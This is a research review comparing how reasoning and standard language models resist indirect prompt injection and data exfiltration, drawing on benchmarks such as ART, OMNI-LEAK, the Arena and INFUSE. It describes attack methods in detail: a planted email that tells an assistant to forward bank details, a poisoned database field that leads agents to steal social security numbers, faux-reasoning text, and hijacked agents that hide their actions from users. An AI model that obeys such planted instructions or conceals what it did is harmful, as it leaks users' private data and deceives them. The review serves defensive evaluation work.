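# Prompt injection and data leakage in AI agents: do reasoning models resist better than standard models?

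## What are prompt injection and data leakage, and what counts as a reasoning model?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows it as though the software's developer or user had given the instruction. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as an email account, a web browser, a database or a command line. Agents spend much of their time processing text that strangers wrote. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition to attack such systems, name emails, documents and code repositories as typical places for injected instructions. An agent that follows such instructions may delete files, spend money, or send private data to someone who should not have it.

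Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which could plausibly make them harder to fool. Whether it does depends a good deal on what "reasoning" means and what counts as a successful attack.

### One request and one planted message

Suppose a woman asks her email assistant to summarise the messages that arrived overnight. The assistant consists of a language model and a program around it. The program gives the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request. The model can open the mailbox only by writing a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its settings. The program detects the tool call, fetches the unread messages, adds them below the earlier text, and runs the model again on all of it.

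The assistant gets back twelve messages, eleven of them ordinary and one from an unknown address. The unknown sender has written a plausible paragraph about an invoice, followed by a passage meant for the assistant rather than the user. The passage describes searching for recent bank details and forwarding any results to an outside address as a routine part of processing the mailbox. The sender may have put it in a part of the message that mail programs don't display, in which case the user wouldn't notice it even if she opened the email.

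If the model treats the passage as material to summarise, the summary includes a line about an odd message from a stranger, and the attack fails. If it treats the passage as part of its task, it writes a tool call that searches the mailbox for bank details. The program runs the search, and the model writes a second call to email those details to the attacker. The program sends the email because the developer gave the assistant permission to send mail. Finally, the model writes a summary that looks fine. The attacker needed only the user's email address, not her password or access to her computer.

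In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives that name to the combination that makes this possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and an ability to communicate with the outside world that an attacker could use to steal data. Rahman and Kim (2026) built a laboratory test around the same three ingredients in *The Framing Gap*. Removing any one of them prevents this theft, but an agent that cannot send anything out could still be tricked into deleting the mailbox.

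An agent can leak data even through a tool that only fetches web pages, by writing the stolen data into the web address it requests. VentureBeat reported an attack on Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's files. Researchers at the security firm PromptArmor planted a document with hidden instructions in a folder of confidential files, and the agent sent private data out through Anthropic's own web domain, which the product's restrictions allowed as a trusted destination. The attack worked on Claude Haiku, a smaller model, and on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time.

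Data leakage is private data reaching someone who should not have it. Exfiltration is leakage caused by an attacker, as in the mailbox and Cowork cases. An agent can also leak data without an attacker, for instance by mentioning a user's medical appointment in a message to her employer when she only wanted to move a meeting. A defence that detects planted instructions does not prevent this second kind of leak.

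### Why the model has no wall between instructions and data

Older software had a similar problem. When websites pasted a visitor's text into a database command, visitors could slip in their own commands. Programmers dealt with this by passing the text through a separate channel whose contents the database never executes. A language model has no such channel. It processes the system prompt, the user's request and the stranger's email as one long sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words). ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes Willison: "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

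Developers put markers into the sequence to show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins, and they train models to give less authority to tool output. But the markers are themselves tokens, and no code enforces the lower authority, which the model learned from examples. A blanket rule against following instructions in tool results would not work either, because users often want the model to follow them, as in "Do what Anna asks in her last email."

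An experiment by Rahman and Kim illustrates the confusion. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a standard model, a dummy secret and a policy that forbade disclosing it, then had it summarise a web page they had tampered with. Ten types of openly worded attack never worked, but when they reworded the same leak as a routine technical step, it succeeded in 31.9% of trials. When they removed the confidentiality policy, the openly worded attacks still failed every time and the reworded ones succeeded in 38.1% of trials, a rise within the variation between identical runs. The policy therefore had little effect. Rahman and Kim's interpretation is that the model mistook the planted instruction for part of its task and carried it out, rather than that the reworded attacks overcame a refusal. They tested a simplified agent that takes a single action, so the result still needs to be confirmed on a more complex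 one.

All of these are indirect prompt injections, in which a third party plants instructions in content that the agent reads while working for its user. The victim is the user, such as the email assistant's owner. In a direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker, and types into the chat window to get around the developer's rules. A jailbreak is a similar attack in which the user tries to get a model to produce content that its safety training would make it refuse.

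Success rates also differ between direct and indirect attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a public competition in spring 2025, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The direct attacks covered one category of goal that the indirect attacks did not, which may explain part of the gap, but the gap also appears within each category that both covered. For breaches of confidentiality, the success rates were 29.8% for indirect attacks and 7.8% for direct ones.

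### Four things that people mean by "reasoning"

A standard model goes straight from what it has read to its answer or tool call. A reasoning model is trained to first write a reasoning trace, intermediate text in which it works through the problem. With the planted email, the model might note in its trace that the user never asked for anything to be forwarded, and then ignore the passage. It might also use the trace to work out, step by step, how to find the bank details. Reasoning therefore gives the model a chance to check the planted text, but the check isn't independent, because the same network writes the trace and the tool call with that text in its context throughout. Some attackers also use "faux reasoning", a common strategy in the 2025 competition, in which they write text that looks like a reasoning trace where the model has already approved the forbidden action.

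Claims about whether "reasoning" helps can refer to four different things.

One way to compare classes of model is to test a reasoning model, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, against a standard model, such as GPT-4o. These models also differ in size, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain a difference in resistance.

Thinking mode is a setting within one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a "hybrid reasoning model" that lets users switch between a default mode, which answers quickly, and an "extended thinking" mode, which deliberates first. Every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 3.7 has had this switch. Testing one model in both modes is a much cleaner experiment than comparing two different models, because everything else stays the same. Anthropic's tables confusingly call the mode *without* extended thinking "standard thinking".

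Some developers let users choose how long a model reasons, and the same model may behave differently after thinking briefly than after thinking at length. These controls do not always affect only the reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* presents the model's "effort" setting as a way to trade capability against time and cost, but the setting affects every token the model writes, so turning it down shortens tool calls and final answers as well as the reasoning.

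Reasoning can also mean an ability, which researchers measure with test scores. A common choice is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer with a web search. A model can score well without a reasoning stage. GPT-4.5, a standard model about ten times the size of GPT-4o or more, beats it on capability tests, though neither model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Zou and colleagues used GPQA scores as a stand-in for capability when they asked whether more capable models resist attacks better, which is a different question from whether reasoning models do.

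### Two benchmarks: AgentDojo and ART

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, tests agents in four simulated settings: a bank account, a Slack chat, an office workspace with email and calendar, and a travel-booking service. Each test pairs an ordinary user task with an attacker's goal, and the software plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task. It then checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both checks are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack but fail the user's task.

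The Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark comes from the 2025 competition, which the security company Gray Swan hosted and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored with several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, in 44 invented settings such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and Zou and colleagues chose 4,700 of these for the benchmark. It covers leaks of confidential information, forbidden actions, prohibited content and agents that adopt goals in conflict with their rules, so an ART score doesn't measure data leakage alone.

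### Counting successful attacks

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The choice of denominator can change the result substantially. Dividing the competition's successes by all of its attempts gives about 3.4%. Zou and colleagues report an overall rate of 12.7% because they divide by user sessions, and a participant could make many attempts in a session. As a control, Rahman and Kim count a success only if the agent leaks the secret after reading the tampered page but not after reading a clean version of the same page.

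An attacker who fails once can try again, and sending a second email costs nothing. For this reason many tests also report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts on the same target works. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent of each other, then one attempt fails with probability 1 − p and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability of at least one success is what remains:

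1 − (1 − p)^k

Anthropic published a chart of ART results when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. With the model's thinking mode on, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* both report these figures.

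| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | Formula with p = 4.7% | Two kinds of target (see below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The formula's estimate is slightly too high at 10 attempts and far too high at 100, probably because 4.7% is an average over targets that differ in difficulty. Some targets are compromised quickly, and further attempts on them add nothing to the total, so later gains can come only from the harder ones. Whenever targets differ in this way and attempts on each one are independent, the true success rate over repeated attempts is lower than the formula gives.

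A toy calculation assumes that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of succeeding against any one of 63% of the targets and no chance against the other 37%. Its results, in the last column of the table, are within half a percentage point of every reported value. With so few data points, this fit cannot show that the targets really fall into two distinct groups, and a smoother spread of difficulty could also fit. The assumption that some targets never fail also covers only this collection of attacks and may not hold for others.

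The results of another test of Opus 4.5 differ even more from the formula. Anthropic later tried 10 attacks in each of 389 web-browsing scenarios, with thinking mode on and no safeguards (filters and checks that a developer places around a model). The attacks succeeded in 6.4% of individual attempts. By the formula, at least one attack would succeed in 48% of scenarios, but the actual figure was 18.8%. Most of the successes evidently came from a minority of weak scenarios.

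The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Rahman and Kim wrote five wordings of one attack on GPT-4o, some of which nearly always worked while others nearly always failed. A single wording picked at random succeeded 52% of the time. Trying three different wordings gave the attacker a 96% chance of at least one success, compared with 89% by the formula, because the attacker never repeated a wording that had already failed.

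The launch figures, including the 63.0%, probably cover direct attacks and jailbreaks as well as indirect attacks. The system card for Opus 4.5 has one ART chart for indirect attacks alone and another for all three. The launch figures seem to match the
 combined chart, because Anthropic's next system card puts Opus 4.5 at only 16.5% within 100 attempts on indirect attacks. Gray Swan and Anthropic had corrected some grading errors in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. Either way, 63% is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a hundred planted emails will defeat the assistant. Opus 5 has since replaced Opus 4.5. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reports an attack success rate for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, on a different benchmark.

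### Static and adaptive attacks

A static attack is fixed in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. Participants in the ART competition attacked adaptively, rewriting their messages after seeing how each agent responded. The benchmark built from the competition is static because it replays their best attempts against models that may be newer than the attacks. AgentDojo accepts new attacks, but a study that runs only the built-in ones is also a static test.

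Static tests take few resources to run and anyone can repeat them, so they are useful for comparing models. However, a model can resist known attacks and still fail against a new one, as Anthropic notes in its system card. Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and human insight to improve as it goes. Withstanding 200 attempts by Shade is harder than withstanding 200 on ART, because each Shade attempt can draw on the earlier ones.

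Even in an adaptive test, the results depend on how strong the attacker is. In November 2025 Anthropic reported results for the Shade attacker against Opus 4.5 in computer-use tasks, where the agent operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. With thinking mode on and no safeguards, Shade's success rate within 200 attempts was 0%. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger version of Shade, and when Anthropic reran the test on the same model in the same mode, the rate was 78.6%. The scenarios were simple and the agent could always find the planted text, which are advantages a real attacker might lack, and Anthropic expects lower rates in actual use.

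## Do reasoning and standard models leak data under the same attack?

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including two reasoning models, against the same attack in a simulated company, where an attacker tries to steal employees' social security numbers. One reasoning model leaked the numbers in about 7% of runs, and the other leaked them once in 3,000 runs. The paper is a preprint submitted to the machine-learning conference ICML.

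### Why access control does not stop the attack

The company's assistant consists of three agents. An orchestrator breaks the user's request into subtasks and passes them to the other two. A database agent turns questions such as "Which department does Mark work in?" into database queries, and an email agent writes and sends messages. Only the orchestrator has a view of the whole system, and the other two agents have no information about each other.

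The database has a public table and a private one, which holds the social security numbers. If the user lacks the necessary privileges, the database agent cannot read the private table or detect that it exists. Jailbreaking the assistant therefore does not give an unprivileged attacker access to the private table, because ordinary software, not the model, enforces the restriction.

She can get around this by using someone else's access. She writes her instructions into the public table, in a field that should contain a department name. When a privileged user asks only about a department and the answer involves that field, the database agent reads the planted text. It then fetches the social security numbers with the privileged user's access and returns them to the orchestrator with a request to email them. The orchestrator passes this on to the email agent, which sends the numbers to the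 attacker.

Naik and colleagues don't specify how the attacker gets her text into the table, since that depends on the company. She might be a junior employee who is allowed to add records, or a customer whose complaint the company's software files automatically.

Access control worked as intended here. It confirmed that the current user may read the private table, but it doesn't check who wrote the text that led to the query. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without authority tricks a program that has authority into using it for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case in which text in an invoice email leads an orchestrator to request a payment. The payment service can confirm that the caller has a valid credential, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email caused the request.

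One possible repair, proposed by Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) in *Conflux*, is to allow an action only if everyone whose text influenced it has permission for it. The attacker's text influenced the query for social security numbers, and she has no permission to read them, so the software would refuse the query.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also give a short proof that a model cannot enforce this rule alone. Suppose the head of personnel writes a sentence in a document, and in an otherwise identical case an attacker writes the same sentence. The model receives the same tokens both times, so any fixed rule based on those tokens gives the same decision both times, and one of the decisions is wrong. Information about who wrote the text has to come from outside the model. This applies equally to reasoning and standard models, because a reasoning trace is generated from the same tokens.

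The proof concerns only worst-case guarantees, so a model could still recognise most real attacks by their content. The proposed rule may also stop the software from fetching private data that the user is entitled to see, once a task has touched a field that anyone can edit. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt make no claim about how many legitimate tasks could still be completed under the rule, and their AgentDojo runs covered only tasks that read data without changing or sending anything.

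### Ten attacks, five models and 3,000 runs each

Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks that use four kinds of persuasion. Three attacks present the theft as a step that must happen before the user's request can proceed. Another three present it as an audit or policy requirement, and three more prescribe an answer format with a place for the stolen numbers. The tenth combines all three approaches.

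Each attack comes in two versions. One uses insider knowledge of the database schema (the names and structure of the tables) and includes the exact command for retrieving the numbers. The other asks for the numbers without saying where they are, as an outsider would have to.

The team paired each attack with five harmless questions about departments, in databases with 5, 20 or 100 rows per table. They ran every combination ten times because a model's output varies from run to run. Ten attacks, five questions and ten repeats make 500 runs for each database and version, or 3,000 runs per model across the three databases and two versions.

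A run counts as a leak only if the correct numbers reach the attacker's email address. It counts as a failed attack if the agent sends them to the wrong address, or if the database agent fetches them but the orchestrator never forwards them. The results therefore measure completed thefts, which are rarer than cases where the planted text influenced a model.

Naik and colleagues report the expected number of queries per leak, E:

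E = ⌈total runs ÷ runs with a leak⌉

The brackets mean the result is rounded up to a whole number. If 30 of 500 runs leak, 500 ÷ 30 is 16.7, and E is 17. A single leak gives an E of 500, and no leaks give an infinite E. Lower values are worse for the company.

E is the reciprocal of the attack success rate, not a forecast of how many queries a real leak would take. It averages over ten attacks, while a real attacker would choose one or a few. All five questions also concern departments, and the planted text is in the department field. A real company's staff would ask many questions that don't involve that field, so a leak there would take more queries in total than E.

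### How often each model leaked

The table gives E for the small, medium and large databases, in that order. The percentages are leak rates across all three databases, calculated from E. Some are approximate because E is rounded.

| Model | Class | E with schema | Leak rate | E without schema | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | Standard | 6, 4, 6 | about 22% | 7, 7, 9 | about 14% |
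| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Reasoning | 17, 17, 9 | about 8% | 18, 20, 14 | about 6% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Standard | 23, 17, 18 | about 5% | 42, 34, 56 | 2.4% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | Reasoning | 500, no leaks, no leaks | 0.07% | no leaks | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | Standard, with an optional thinking mode | no leaks | 0% | no leaks | 0% |

Naik and colleagues give two values of E for GPT-4.1 mini on the large database without the schema: 9 in their main results and 13 in a later comparison of setups. The 9 is probably correct, because their breakdown by type of attack implies between 54 and 62 leaks in 500 runs, which fits an E of 9. An E of 13 would mean only about 40 leaks. If 13 were correct, GPT-4.1 mini would be roughly level with Gemini 2.5 Flash on that database but still the leakiest model overall.

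Without the schema, the leak rate fell by about a quarter for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a third for GPT-4.1 mini and more than half for GPT-4.1. Naik and colleagues call the difference not substantial. That seems a little strong for GPT-4.1, but hiding the schema didn't stop the attack, since the database agent can look up the tables itself. Database size made no consistent difference to E, but the attacker gained more from the large database, where a successful attack took all 100 social security numbers at once.

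The wording of the attack mattered much more. On the large database without the schema, GPT-4.1 has an average E of 56, but the combined attack succeeded about once in 10 queries, so the average understates the model's vulnerability to that wording. Attacks that presented the theft as a necessary first step and attacks that prescribed a format never succeeded there.

An attack could keep a model from answering correctly even when the model leaked no data. Without an attack, o4-mini answered all the harmless questions correctly. With planted text in the database, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 91%, depending on the database and version, compared with 94% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-4.1 leaked less than GPT-4.1 mini but also answered fewer questions correctly under attack, so the planted text must often have disrupted its work without causing a leak.

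Some of this lost accuracy may come from the test's design. One question asks for the longest department name, and the attacker's text sits in the department field, so it is arguably the literal answer. In a log published by Naik and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 excluded the entry as illegitimate and gave the longest genuine name.

### What the results can say about reasoning

Naik and colleagues conclude that there is "no consistent pattern or significant difference" between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The ranking has no obvious pattern. From leakiest to most resistant, the models are standard, reasoning, standard, reasoning and standard.

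But five models could hardly have produced a significant difference. There are ten ways to pick two models out of five, so even if reasoning had no effect, the two reasoning models would be the two most resistant about one time in ten by luck. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they call a result significant. The thousands of runs don't help, because they measure each model precisely without adding models to either class. So the experiment provides no evidence that reasoning models are safer as a class, but it can't rule out that they are.

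The closest pair in the test is strong evidence for reasoning. o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini are both smaller OpenAI models, but o4-mini leaked once in 3,000 runs while GPT-4.1 mini leaked more than 500 times. However, Gemini 2.5 Flash also has a reasoning stage and leaked more often than GPT-4.1, which suggests that reasoning alone is not enough to produce that difference. Gemini 2.5 Flash might have leaked even more without its reasoning stage, but the experiment cannot settle this because it includes no standard model from Google. Naik and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller version, but dropped it when it failed to handle simple questions.

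Differences in training could also explain the gap between o4-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Because the test counts only completed thefts, o4-mini may have scored low because it recognised the planted text and ignored it, or because it started to follow the instructions but failed to finish a chain of steps that runs through three agents. The drop in its accuracy under attack is consistent with both having happened.

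This experiment does not cleanly separate reasoning models from standard ones. Naik and colleagues count Claude Sonnet 4 as a non-reasoning model, but it has a thinking mode, and they do not report whether it was on. They also built all their agents with ReAct, a method in which the model alternates written thoughts with tool calls. The standard models therefore probably wrote out some reasoning before they acted, though they lacked a reasoning model's training in it. If writing out thoughts offers any protection, every model tested may have had some.

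Naik and colleagues claim in their abstract that an attacker without insider knowledge can succeed against both reasoning and standard models. In the email agent setup, the only reasoning model that supports this claim is Gemini 2.5 Flash. o4-mini leaked once, in an attack that used the schema, and never leaked in 1,500 runs without it.

Those runs reuse the same ten attacks, so they aren't fully independent and give little indication of how o4-mini would respond to a new one. If they were independent, we could be fairly confident that its true leak rate without the schema is below 0.2%, or one in 500. Even that rate can matter to a company whose staff ask hundreds of questions a day.

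Newer models have since replaced all five, but other researchers cannot rerun the same experiment on them because Naik and colleagues withheld the full set of attacks to prevent misuse. To include OMNI-LEAK in a test of their own safeguards, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, had to rebuild it with new attacks. They ran it on GPT-5.6-Terra, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Grok-4.3. Because the attacks differ, their results cannot be added to the table above. The safeguards cut successful attacks by 71.5% to 86.3%, depending on the model, but those figures pool six benchmarks.

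### Claude Sonnet 4 leaked when the attacker changed the goal

Naik and colleagues also tested setups that have no email agent. Because the attacker can't have the numbers emailed to her, she plants instructions for the database agent to copy them into the public table, where she can read them. The kinds of persuasion and most of the wording stayed the same. This version of the attack works only if the database agent can write to the database, so a read-only account would block it.

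The next table compares the two goals. The copying figures come from a setup with an orchestrator and a database agent. Each cell gives the range of E across the three databases.

| Model | Email, with schema | Copy, with schema | Email, without schema | Copy, without schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 4 | 7–9 | 8–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 3–4 | 14–20 | 24–62 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 8–10 | 34–56 | 42–63 |
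| o4-mini | 500 to no leaks | 16–100 | no leaks | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | 9–12 | no leaks | 78–500 |

When the attacker knew the schema, Claude Sonnet 4 went from no leaks to leaking on about one in ten queries, nearly as often as GPT-4.1, while o4-mini became the most resistant of the five models. The safest model was therefore a standard one in the email results but a reasoning model in the copying results with the schema.

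The rarest leaks in the copying results should be treated with some caution. No whole number of leaks in 500 runs produces values of E such as 78, 225 and 450, so some runs may have failed or gone missing. The more frequent leaks, such as Claude Sonnet 4's with the schema, are far too numerous to be explained by failed or missing runs.

The logs may help explain why Claude Sonnet 4 behaved so differently. When the planted text asked for an email, its database agent consistently identified the text as suspicious. In one log from the copying test, the same agent treated the planted text as a technical obstacle that required it to put the numbers into a field first, and it looked for a way to continue with the query. The database agent doesn't know whether an email agent exists, so the difference most likely came from the planted text.

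Naik and colleagues hypothesise that Anthropic may have trained Claude Sonnet 4 to spot phishing, and that an unfamiliar email address revealed the attack. This fits Rahman and Kim's finding that GPT-4o leaked a secret far more readily when the request looked like a routine technical step. If the hypothesis is right, Claude Sonnet 4's perfect record in the email test reflects its skill at recognising a familiar kind of attack, and another wording might get past it.

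Adding agents also affected each model differently. When the goal was copying without the schema, adding an orchestrator above the database agent roughly quadrupled GPT-4.1's leaks and doubled GPT-4.1 mini's, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked somewhat less. Naik and colleagues also added a report-writing agent and a calendar agent to the email setup. Without the schema, Gemini 2.5 Flash then leaked once every 33 to 46 queries instead of every 14 to 20, and neither o4-mini nor Claude Sonnet 4 leaked. Developers who test a model as a single agent therefore learn rather little about how it will behave alongside other agents.

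### A weak database agent can hide the attack from a strong orchestrator

In each test so far, the same model ran every agent. Companies may prefer to mix models, for example by using an expensive one as the orchestrator and cheaper ones for routine work. Naik and colleagues tried this with their most resistant model, Claude Sonnet 4, and their leakiest, GPT-4.1 mini, in the email setup. The table gives E for the small, medium and large databases.

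| Orchestrator | Database and email agents | E with schema | E without schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 mini | 6, 4, 6 | 7, 7, 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 mini | 14, 15, 16 | 6, 6, 9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84, no leaks, 250 | no leaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | no leaks | no leaks |

The system leaked about once in every 6 to 16 queries when a strong orchestrator directed weak agents, but rarely or never when a weak orchestrator directed strong ones. Naik and colleagues explain that the orchestrator never sees the database entry, only the database agent's report on it. GPT-4.1 mini rephrased the planted instruction in its report, which hid the instruction's source and purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 might have recognised the original text as an attack, but the rephrased version looked like an ordinary request from another agent. *Trust propagation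 and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a general form of this weakness, in which agents may accept instructions and summaries from other agents without verifying their authority.

Against attacks that used the schema, the strong orchestrator still cut leaks by roughly two thirds compared with using GPT-4.1 mini in every role. It didn't help against attacks without the schema. Perhaps a request that mentions a private table by name still looks odd after rephrasing, while a general request for employee data does not. Naik and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and my explanation remains a guess without the full logs.

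The test changed the database agent and the email agent together, so it cannot fully separate their effects, although the database agent is the one that reads the planted text. It also included neither of the two reasoning models. A reasoning orchestrator might flag an email full of social security numbers as a suspicious result of a question about departments, but the test did not measure how often this would happen.

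Naik and colleagues suggest that the downstream agents may matter more for security than the orchestrator. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for systems in which a planner divides the work and an executor carries it out, seems to suggest the opposite. When attackers tampered with an agent's system prompt, corrupting the planner did more damage than corrupting the executor, because the planner's errors carried over into the subtasks.

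The two findings are compatible because the attacks enter at different places. PEAR's attackers can write directly into the planner's instructions, and controlling the planner gives them control of everything below it. The OMNI-LEAK attacker can only write to the database, so the attack must first succeed against the model that reads it. If that model rephrases the attacker's request before passing it on, the orchestrator has to evaluate the request without the injected text that prompted it.

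## Are reasoning models as a group harder to hijack?

Comparisons across many models give no consistent evidence that reasoning models are harder to hijack (turn to an attacker's purpose). In one benchmark of 34 models, most of those tested with reasoning both on and off were more secure with it on. In two other studies, the difference disappears or reverses depending on the scoring or averaging method, and two public competitions found no clear pattern. Most of these comparisons involve models that differ in much more than reasoning.

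### Thirteen models in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week public competition, with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on agents running on 13 models. Of these, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

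The Arena had 41 scenarios. In one, a user asks her agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker wants the agent to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack normally counts only if the agent carries out the harmful action and then conceals it from the user. Software looks for the action in the agent's tool calls, and a language model checks that the final answer gives nothing away. (Seven scenarios use only the first check and two use only the second.)

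The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the share of attempts that led to harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts but met the concealment rule in only roughly half of those, so its published success rate is 8.5%. For data theft, the 16% may be more relevant, because a user who later learns that her bank details went to a stranger cannot get them back.

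Participants also had advantages that few real attackers have. They could read the agent's whole conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, attackers defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and Opus 4.5 in 13.

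Hijacking attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, 3.1% against computer-use agents and 2.5% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was more vulnerable in computer use (16.2%) than in tool use (8.9%), as was Opus 4.5 (1.1% and 0.6%). The coding scenarios drew on transcripts from real coding tools, and Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the models' safety training may have included similar material.

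More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, attack success tended to fall as scores rose on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, but only weakly (r = −0.31). The scores account for about a tenth of the variation in attack success between models.

The p-value is 0.3, so if ability and resistance were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would turn up about three times in ten. With 13 models, r would have to reach about 0.55 in either direction to pass the usual 0.05 threshold, so a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected in the Arena.

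The science scores also came from outside the competition, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. A published score may come from a model with its thinking mode on, but the Arena ran most models with it off.

### Only three of the thirteen had thinking on

The Arena has too few models with thinking on to test whether reasoning helps. Some models had no thinking mode, so for fairness Dziemian and colleagues turned it off in all the others except Kimi K2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table compares those three with two Claude models that ran without thinking.

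| Model | Developer | Thinking | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Off | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Off | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | On | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | On | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | On | 8.5% |

The three models that had thinking turned on had an average attack success rate of 4.9%, compared with 3.2% for all attempts in the competition. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for the higher average. The other two models average about 3%, so these figures are weak evidence that thinking makes agents easier to hijack.

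Haiku 4.5 with thinking on resisted attacks slightly less well than larger Claude models with thinking off. Thinking may still have helped it, but the Arena didn't include Haiku 4.5 with thinking off for comparison. Dziemian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2 both ways, and it resisted somewhat better with thinking on.

### Nineteen models at a command line

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer jobs. The agent works at a command line inside an isolated container, on tasks such as fixing a bug or setting up a software package. It reads the result of each command before writing the next. The researchers plant an instruction in something the agent will probably read, such as a project file, a configuration file or the output of a program.

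INFUSE combines 40 tasks with 56 attacks. Eleven try to steal data such as passwords or access keys, while others try to create administrator accounts, disable safety checks or install poisoned packages. The main results cover 26,220 attacked runs with no added defence.

Each run gets two security scores. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, is used to judge from the record of the run whether the injection influenced what the agent did. A software check looks for concrete traces of the attack, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's server. On average, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs by GPT-4o-mini's score and 15.4% by the software check.

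By the judge's count, attack success rates ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano shared the second-lowest rate, 8.4%. A spending limit cut many of Sonnet 4.6's runs short, so its 3.2% isn't evidence of resistance. The software check also found attack traces in 11.4% of Sonnet 4.6's runs.

A capable reasoning model can still do badly. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, about twice the rate for the newer GPT-5.4 and three times the rate for the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as prerequisites for the task and carried them out along with the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who looked only at the finished work would rarely have had reason to suspect an attack.

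### The two scoring methods disagree about reasoning

INFUSE does not report an average for reasoning models, so the group averages below are rough estimates from its results, with every model weighted equally. Nguyen and colleagues identify five models as "thinking-capable" and ran them with each provider's default amount of reasoning.

| Model or group | Language-model judge | Software check |
|---|---|---|
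| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 8.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 11.4% |
| **Average of these five** | **14.1%** | **15.7%** |
| **Average of the other 14** | **21.5%** | **15.3%** |

The thinking-capable models look much safer by the judge's scores, but the software check shows practically no difference. The five models in that group were only examples, so others may belong there. Moving Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason, into the group leaves a gap of about eight percentage points by the judge's scores and half a point by the software check.

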